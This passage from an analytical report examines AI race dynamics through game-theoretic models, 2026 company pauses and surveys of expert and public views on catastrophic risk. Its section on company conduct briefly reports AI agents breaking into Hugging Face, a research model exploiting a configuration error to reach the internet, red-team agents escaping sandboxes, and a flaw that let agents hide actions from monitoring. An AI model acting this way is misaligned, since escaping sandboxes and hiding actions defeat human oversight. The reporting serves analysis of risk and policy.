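follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A country deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. This leaves

*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

Each country deploys if the prize is worth more than this, however large *D* is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the follower gets nothing. Each country will deploy for any prize above 12.5, whether its loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or 1,000. But the leader can expect to be better off than if nobody had deployed only if the prize is above 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second (own calculation). Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the suicide region, because countries deploy there even though the winner can expect to end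 up worse off than if nobody had. In this version of the model, a worse catastrophe widens that range without changing the prize above which countries deploy.

Fear can speed up deployment if each country thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If each believes its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the other's only 70 per cent, deploying first seems to make a catastrophe less likely. If the loss from a catastrophe is 50, each country will deploy for any prize above 6.25. If the loss is 100, each will deploy even for a prize worth nothing (own calculation). At most one of them can be right about whose system is safer. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have justified their companies' part in the race.

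### What the cancellation depends on

Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so if one country waits, the other deploys. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose a pace before the race begins, when a rival may still be willing to hold back. If the rival is willing, accelerating would create a danger that neither country would otherwise face, so the fear of catastrophe is a reason not to accelerate. If the rival is certain to race, the two models give the same result.

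Tan also treats second place as worth almost nothing. If second place were worth more, the loss from catastrophe would still cancel out, but the countries would have less reason to hurry. In the example with *D* = 100, a follower's share of 40 per cent would raise the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together (own calculation from Tan's formulas). Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings. A decisive strategic advantage would be hard to share because the winner could ignore the agreement.

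The assumption that waiting does not lower the risk is harder to defend. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, but he compares the leader and the follower at a single moment, so he leaves the benefit of more research out of their choice. If another year of research cut the risk from 40 to 36 per cent, each country's expected loss would fall by 4 if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, and by 40 if it meant a loss of 1,000 (own calculation). A country that expected its rival to wait as well would have a good reason to delay, and a stronger one if the catastrophe would be worse.

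Even if all three assumptions hold, only the severity of the catastrophe cancels out. Its probability still matters, because a leader whose AGI fails also loses the prize. If a country lowers its estimate of the chance that its system is safe from 80 to 40 per cent, its threshold for deployment doubles from 12.5 to 25. If it dismisses the danger completely, the threshold falls to 10 (own calculation). These differences matter when the prize is about as large as the cost of deployment, but they would hardly affect a government that thought it was competing for control of the world.

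This also weakens Tan's prediction about warning shots, his term for serious but survivable disasters. He expects them to do little to slow a race unless governments respond by changing what competitors stand to gain or lose. That follows if people learn from a disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But after a real accident they would probably also learn that their systems are less safe than they thought, and in his formula this does make a country more reluctant to deploy.

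Abraham and colleagues share one of Tan's less plausible assumptions, that both countries suffer *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. Holding back against a racing rival therefore does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose instead that the countries suffer *c* only if an accelerating country wins. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3 again, a country will then hold back alongside a careful rival if *c* is above 2.3, and even against a racing one if *c* is above 5.3 (own calculation). Enough fear then restrains a country whatever its rival does, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

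This version is more realistic if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could then stop the loser from finishing a dangerous system. Such an advantage therefore gives countries more reason to race, but it also makes winning carefully more valuable.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster is possible only while the most capable AI system is ahead of safety research. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down until that research catches up, but the follower can't, because its system isn't the most capable. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest that the companies can improve their AI. The paper calls the yearly probability of disaster the hazard.

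The authors compare racing, in which both companies always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they advance together at the speed of safety research once they are level with it. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard is the same however far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, the results are:

| Hazard | What is stable |
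|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two values | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed that racing allows. When both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and if the hazard is smaller than this, they are better off racing together than pacing together. If the hazard is in the middle range, both would prefer to pace, but each does best to race if its rival is certain to race, as in a trust game. If the hazard is above the higher value, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the risk it avoids outweighs the profits it gives up.

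Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half the top speed of capabilities. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, and pacing is the only stable outcome if it is above 10 per cent. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent (own calculation). Less fear would then be enough to make companies hold back, because they would give up less progress by pacing.

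In the middle range, pacing also depends on how soon each company would notice if the other secretly sped up. The next table shows how long that delay can be before pacing breaks down (own calculation). It again assumes safety research at half speed, and a company that discounts future profits by 30 per cent a year. The proportions come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and nobody has measured them for real companies.

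| Hazard per year | Longest delay before a rival notices |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

If companies think the hazard is 8 per cent, they can avoid racing even with a good deal of secrecy. At 6 per cent, they need to learn about each other's progress within about ten months to avoid it, and at 4 per cent they will race however open they are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help them learn of each other's progress sooner.

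### What companies did in 2026

The heads of the leading companies have said they want to slow down. In September, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier" by developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

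OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, the month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The September pause was short. OpenAI fixed its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before doing so, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists their findings, including escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

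Later in October, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic delayed in November for a different reason. It wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay announcing the delay, in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and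 rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

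A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI as echoing Amodei's call for guardrails.

These statements are weak evidence that the companies are in a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, each side prefers a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, so its leaders could sincerely call for a general slowdown and still race whatever their rivals did. The two games differ in whether a company would stay slow if it knew that its rivals had slowed. A limit on future superintelligence doesn't test this, because it may not require anyone to slow down for some time.

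### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI's pauses don't show that fear of a shared catastrophe restrained it, because a company that cared nothing about such a catastrophe might still have paused to avoid more break-ins. An incident also harms the company that causes it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A private loss like this does not cancel in Tan's model, since the follower doesn't bear it. If an unsafe deployment would cause the leader an extra loss of 50 that its rival would not share, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 12.5 to 25 (own calculation). Tan wants governments to create such losses deliberately, by making developers put up money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate.

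OpenAI might also have had to pause to make progress. A developer can't run long experiments with agents that keep escaping from them, so the time spent on repairs may not have set OpenAI back much in the race. The September pause was too short to test whether OpenAI would let a competitor overtake it. Outsiders mostly learn about the pauses that companies choose to announce, and they don't see the delays that companies consider and reject.

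Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. It is still limited evidence, because much of the work protects model weights from theft, which Anthropic would want even if it feared only its competitors. The company also had the money to wait. UA.News points out that it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would still lead after a six-week delay, though by half as much.

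thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also sceptical of Anthropic's broader strategy, which the company calls a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice that competitors will feel pressure to copy. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost. But to set this example from the front, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence itself, which pushes the others to race too. By Amodei's own admission, a company could set the same example from second place.

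The delay suggests that a leading company will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety even without an accident, but it is little evidence of whether that company would give up first place. Amodei's promise to extend the delay could test that if Anthropic's safeguards are not ready in January and a competitor has released a better model by then.

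## What the public and researchers disagree about

The danger of a catastrophe restrains a competitor only if that competitor believes in it. Some people who say AI is no threat think it will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone, while others expect powerful AI soon but trust engineers to control it. People who agree that AI is dangerous may still see no point in slowing down while their rivals carry on.

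### Four disputes

The first dispute is about whether very capable AI is coming. Sarah Kreps, for example, puts AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time to prepare.

People also disagree about whether such AI would be dangerous. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, thinks the risk of a catastrophe is overstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which he argues that AI will develop gradually and that people will build defences as it does. For example, he expects that if AI systems try to manipulate people, each person's own AI assistant will block the attempts, much as a spam filter blocks spam.

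People who agree that AI is dangerous still differ over how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Others use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless safeguards improve, where catastrophic harm meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

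People disagree about whether slowing down would help. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, objects that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that they could simply stop.

The first of these disputes concerns *doubt about power*, disbelief that AI will be very capable. The second and third concern *doubt about danger*, disbelief that very capable AI would be hard to control or otherwise catastrophic. Someone who doubts AI's power has little reason to race for it, unlike someone who doubts only the danger. The fourth dispute involves neither doubt, since a person can expect a catastrophe and still want to race.

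A single estimate of the risk doesn't reveal which doubt someone has. The chance of a catastrophe caused by very capable AI is

(chance that such AI arrives) × (chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does).

Two people can both tell a pollster that the chance of a catastrophe from such AI is 5 per cent, yet disagree about how likely the AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. One might think it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The other might be sure that it will arrive and 95 per cent confident that it will be safe (own calculation).

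### Disagreement, ignorance and uncertainty

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom), cover almost the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree, but two researchers who both put the chance at 10 per cent share the same uncertainty, even if one stresses the 10 per cent in public and the other the 90. Someone who has never thought about the question can also write down 10 per cent just to give an answer.

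Some doubt comes from people who gain by spreading it. Field compares AI with climate change, where scepticism about the science delayed action. Surveys are bad at detecting this because people who pick up a misleading argument usually repeat it sincerely. People who warn of danger can also be suspected of self-interest, since a frightening product sounds powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of twelve current and former laboratory employees interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

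*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which optimists and pessimists shared some uncertainty. Many who expected AI to turn out well still gave some weight to an extremely bad outcome, and many pessimists gave some weight to an extremely good one.

### What AI researchers expect

That survey is part of a series that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

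One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Researchers | Year by which they saw a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Researchers' doubts about how powerful AI will become seem to have shrunk quickly. But in the 2024 survey, the forecast for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so those machines should be able to do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the dates are so far apart. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that many researchers have no settled view.

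Researchers in the survey also estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was about 18 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

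The median doubled, but researchers have probably become only somewhat more worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In 2023 that share was already between 38 and 51 per cent, according to figures in Roussel and colleagues, and one version of the question already had a median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

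Nine out of ten people did not reply, and the worried may have been keener to take part. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried and unworried people within each group may still have responded at different rates. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at those six venues. This could make the researchers' forecasts too cautious. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. The laboratory researchers see the newest systems first, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to work at a laboratory.

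Most researchers have greater worries about AI than catastrophe. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. These results are consistent with the median of 10 per cent, because a person can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about one that is already happening.

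Researchers are most evenly split over how fast AI should develop. In 2024, 34 per cent said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose a slower one. Yet 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the speed of AI development. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly 10 points (own calculation), and the question differed from the one AI Impacts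 asked, so the survey is only weak evidence that researchers have turned against rapid development.

Researchers in the Cybernews survey disagreed widely about how close AI is to AGI. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Sixty-four per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but 49 per cent expected AI's long-term effect to be good. More than a tenth of the researchers must have held both views (own calculation).

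### Familiarity and worry

Field wanted to know why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
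|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

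The first statement expresses doubt about power and the next two express doubt about danger. Field found that the answers cluster into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that its makers can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are loose, however, and at least a fifth of the participants agreed both that people exaggerate the risks and that researchers should still be concerned about them (own calculation).

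Field found that the least worried participants knew least about AI safety. Of all participants, 63 per cent had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

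This could mean that experts dismiss the danger because they haven't understood it, or that worry leads people to learn about AI safety. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and worried people invented most of its vocabulary. Believers in astrology probably know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence that the astronomers are mistaken. Field's most worried participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning methods, so an unworried engineer could argue by the same reasoning that they are afraid because they don't know how the systems work.

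How Field recruited participants makes a selection effect more likely. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship on AI risk, which is unlikely to attract people who think the risk is imaginary. There were also very few of them. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven (own calculation).

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some experts the main arguments and seeing whether they changed their minds. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. But that left only about 28 people per passage (own calculation), too few to measure small changes reliably.

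His survey weakens one argument for complacency. If many experts who dismiss the danger have never encountered the main arguments that it is real, their dismissal counts for less than if they had considered those arguments and rejected them. Hearing the arguments might not change their minds, though, and some doubters, including LeCun, already know the arguments well.

### What optimists and pessimists argue about

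Koçak and colleagues studied people who have thought about the question, using long interviews with scientists and technology leaders on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down the guests' statements into claims about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared each optimistic one with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of these pairs, compared with 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs, so the dispute over existential risk is unusually direct.

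The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a countermeasure to follow each new threat. Yampolskiy thinks controlling AI permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

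LeCun thinks AI is manageable partly because he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Doubt about the danger can therefore depend on doubt that a small lead could be decisive, and evidence that one company was pulling far ahead should weaken both.

Disputes about forecasts and causes should be easier to settle than disputes about values, because events will eventually prove somebody wrong. A harder case is whether people could recover from a failure of control, since the only conclusive evidence that they can't might be a failure they don't recover from. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which opposing experts held structured discussions for months, but their views converged little.

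Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any larger group, and three-quarters of the conclusions in the study depended on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. The results are better evidence of how prominent people argue than of how researchers in general reach their views.

### What the public believes

Polls often don't distinguish between general concern about AI, belief in a catastrophe, and how much either matters to voters. Three recent polls covered loss of control over AI, catastrophe, or the speed of AI development. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери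 контроля над ИИ* reports a Russian poll by Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science.

| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 American adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The same poll | How likely is AI to become so advanced that humans can no longer control it? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, American adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
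| The same poll | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Russian Field, November 2026, 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may get out of human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated, 10% unsure |

It is hard to know what the 53 per cent meant, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction might well call it "somewhat likely", and so might someone who expects it. The figure also doesn't prove that fear has grown since 2023. In another YouGov poll that year, cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, but people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely.

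Other worries, such as job loss, are more common. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) found that 84 per cent of voters see AI as a threat to American workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

Americans and Russians give broadly similar answers about control of AI, but the two countries differ in which age group is more worried. Americans under 30 are more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60. In Russia, 68 per cent of people over 60 think fears of losing control are justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30. These results don't show what people in China or the European Union think.

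The American public seems to expect less from AI than experts do and to be more pessimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

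Most Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while 80 per cent thought the same of human control. But respondents could call as many things important as they liked, so their answers don't show what they would give up. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, cited in NDTV's article on extinction, offered something closer to a real choice, and 65 per cent favoured American companies pacing their development if China doesn't agree to a common pace. That result could easily change with how a pollster describes the Chinese threat.

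CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most voters thought AI does more harm than good. But earlier CBS polling had traced the unpopularity of data centres to their effects on the environment and resources, so a vote against a data centre is poor evidence that the voter fears extinction from AI.

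### Denial, low priority or division

The polls suggest that Americans and Russians are worried about the threat rather than denying it. Fewer than a third of Russian respondents chose "exaggerated", even though the question offered it as an equal alternative. In the American exit poll, AI data centres ranked behind at least one other issue, but they mattered to half the electorate, so "low priority" would be too strong. However, the issue was data centres near people's homes, and fear of catastrophe may have had little to do with it.

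Researchers fit the third description in that they are divided over how likely a catastrophe is and whether to slow down, but most of them don't dismiss the danger. The 49 per cent who put the chance below 10 per cent in AI Impacts' survey include people who would say 5 per cent, and few engineers would accept that risk of a bridge collapsing. Some experts firmly believe the danger is close to zero, and LeCun argues this openly, but the surveys suggest that uncertainty is far more common.

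## How disagreement about the danger changes a race

Competitors may doubt that AI will be powerful, that it is dangerous, both or neither. A race can slow when they doubt AI's power, but it can become more reckless when they doubt only the danger.

| | Thinks very powerful AI would be dangerous | Thinks very powerful AI would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Expects very powerful AI | Large prize, strong reason for care | Large prize, little reason for care |
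| Doubts that it will come | Small prize, little fear for now | Small prize, little fear |

Competitors in the bottom row may still rush products to market, but they have no reason to risk everything to finish first. The most reckless competitors are at the top right. Critics may slow the race if they persuade a government that superintelligence is hype, but they make it more dangerous if they persuade the government only that the predicted catastrophe is hype.

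### Why doubt about power slows a race

A state that doubts its AI will be powerful expects to gain less by winning, but it also has less to fear, because an AI too weak to dominate anyone is less likely to cause a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two effects cancel. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its AI will be powerful enough to matter, and that otherwise it makes no difference who wins. Its expected gain from racing and its expected loss from a catastrophe are then both 30 per cent of what they would be if the AI were certain to be that powerful, so if racing was the better choice without the doubt, it still is.

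The cost of racing, which the model leaves out, changes the decision because it doesn't shrink with the prize. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a race where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and small leads matter a lot (σ = 0.1), and each thinks a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 1). If the rival races, racing is worth 0.22 more than pausing, so a state facing a racing cost of 0.05 should race only if it puts the chance of powerful AI above 23 per cent. If the rival pauses, racing is worth only 0.07 more, and the state would need to put that chance at 69 per cent or higher (own calculation).

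Uncertainty about a technology's value can also make waiting attractive. Tan cites Weeds (2002) on two companies competing for a patent. If the invention's value is uncertain enough, both may hold off, watching each other, until it becomes clearer.

Restraint that comes from doubting the prize lasts only as long as the doubt. One impressive system could convince everybody at once that the prize is real, before they had thought much about the danger.

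### When rivals fear a catastrophe unequally

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their model is easy to extend to differing beliefs because each state compares its own *C* with its own thresholds. The extension and all its figures are this report's own calculations.

Each of the same two evenly matched states always races if its *C* is below 1.59 and always pauses if its *C* is above 8.86. If both have *C* = 3, they are in a trust game and can pause together. If one has *C* = 5 and the other *C* = 1, the less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state can then expect a payoff of −0.43 if it pauses alone and −0.33 if it races too, so both race, even though their average *C* is still 3.

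The less worried state doesn't gain from the race either. It expects 0.28 if both race and 0.50 if both pause. It races because it would expect 0.57 if it raced while the other paused. It would therefore benefit from a binding agreement to pause, even though it would break a promise that nobody could enforce.

If one state is ahead, it matters which of them is less worried.

| Position of the state with *C* = 1 (its rival has *C* = 5) | What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
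|---|---|---|
| Level | Both race | 15% |
| Ahead by 0.2 in capability | Both race or both pause | 15% or none |
| Behind by 0.2 in capability | Only the less worried state races | 6% |

A frontrunner will hold back at a lower level of fear than a laggard will, because it will probably win anyway. Suppose both states start with *C* = 1 and race. If campaigners convince only the frontrunner that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe victory is good, the risk falls from 15 to 6 per cent. If they convince only the laggard, a full pause becomes possible, but only if each state trusts the other.

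### When rivals disagree about how likely a catastrophe is

So far both states have accepted that a hurried system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and have differed only over how bad it would be. Many real disputes are about the probability. Let *r* be the risk a state perceives, and keep the speed it gains by racing fixed. A level state will then pause alongside a pausing rival only if

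*C* ≥ 0.388/*r* − 1.

| Perceived risk, *r* | *C* needed to pause with a pausing rival | *C* needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.8 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A state that sees a 1 per cent risk will hold back only if it thinks a catastrophe would be almost 38 times as bad as a safe victory is good. That isn't absurd if the catastrophe is human extinction, but few governments reason this way about small risks. Doubt about the danger also makes an agreement less attractive. With *C* = 1, a state that sees a 15 per cent risk values a mutual pause 0.225 more than a mutual race, but a state that sees a 1 per cent risk values it only 0.015 more. Even a small loss from delay would outweigh a gain of 0.015.

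The average of the two states' risk estimates is as misleading as the average of their values of *C*. If both states have *C* = 3 and see a 15 per cent risk, they can pause together. If one instead sees a 5 per cent risk and the other 25 per cent, the average is still 15, but the first will race and the second will follow.

A higher perceived risk may make people less careful. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who argue that when people think a catastrophe is more likely, they are less sure of having a future, so they become more impatient and invest less in prevention. The model can't show this effect, because everything in it happens at once.

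### The unilateralist's curse

In the race model, an unworried state draws its rival into the race because both want to win. The most optimistic competitor can decide for everyone even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it would be good for all. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

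Suppose the step is deploying an AI system whose true value to the world is −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer deploys the system by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58 per cent,

and with ten it is 82 per cent (own calculation). The group deploys harmful systems too often even though no member is biased.

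The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. Other physicists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak.

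The same arithmetic works against agreements, because one developer can block a universal pause just as one optimist can deploy carelessly. If a pause would be worth +1 and all five developers have to join it, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is also 58 per cent.

These figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five made the same error, the chance of a harmful deployment would be 16 per cent, the same as for one developer. If half of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, it would be 41 per cent (own calculation). Developers hire from the same universities and rely on many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the curse weaker than it would be with independent errors.

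Correlated errors also make the problem harder to fix. If five developers made errors independently, agreeing to deploy only after a majority vote would cut the chance of a harmful deployment from 58 to 3 per cent. If they all made the same error, the chance would be 16 per cent with or without the vote (own calculation).

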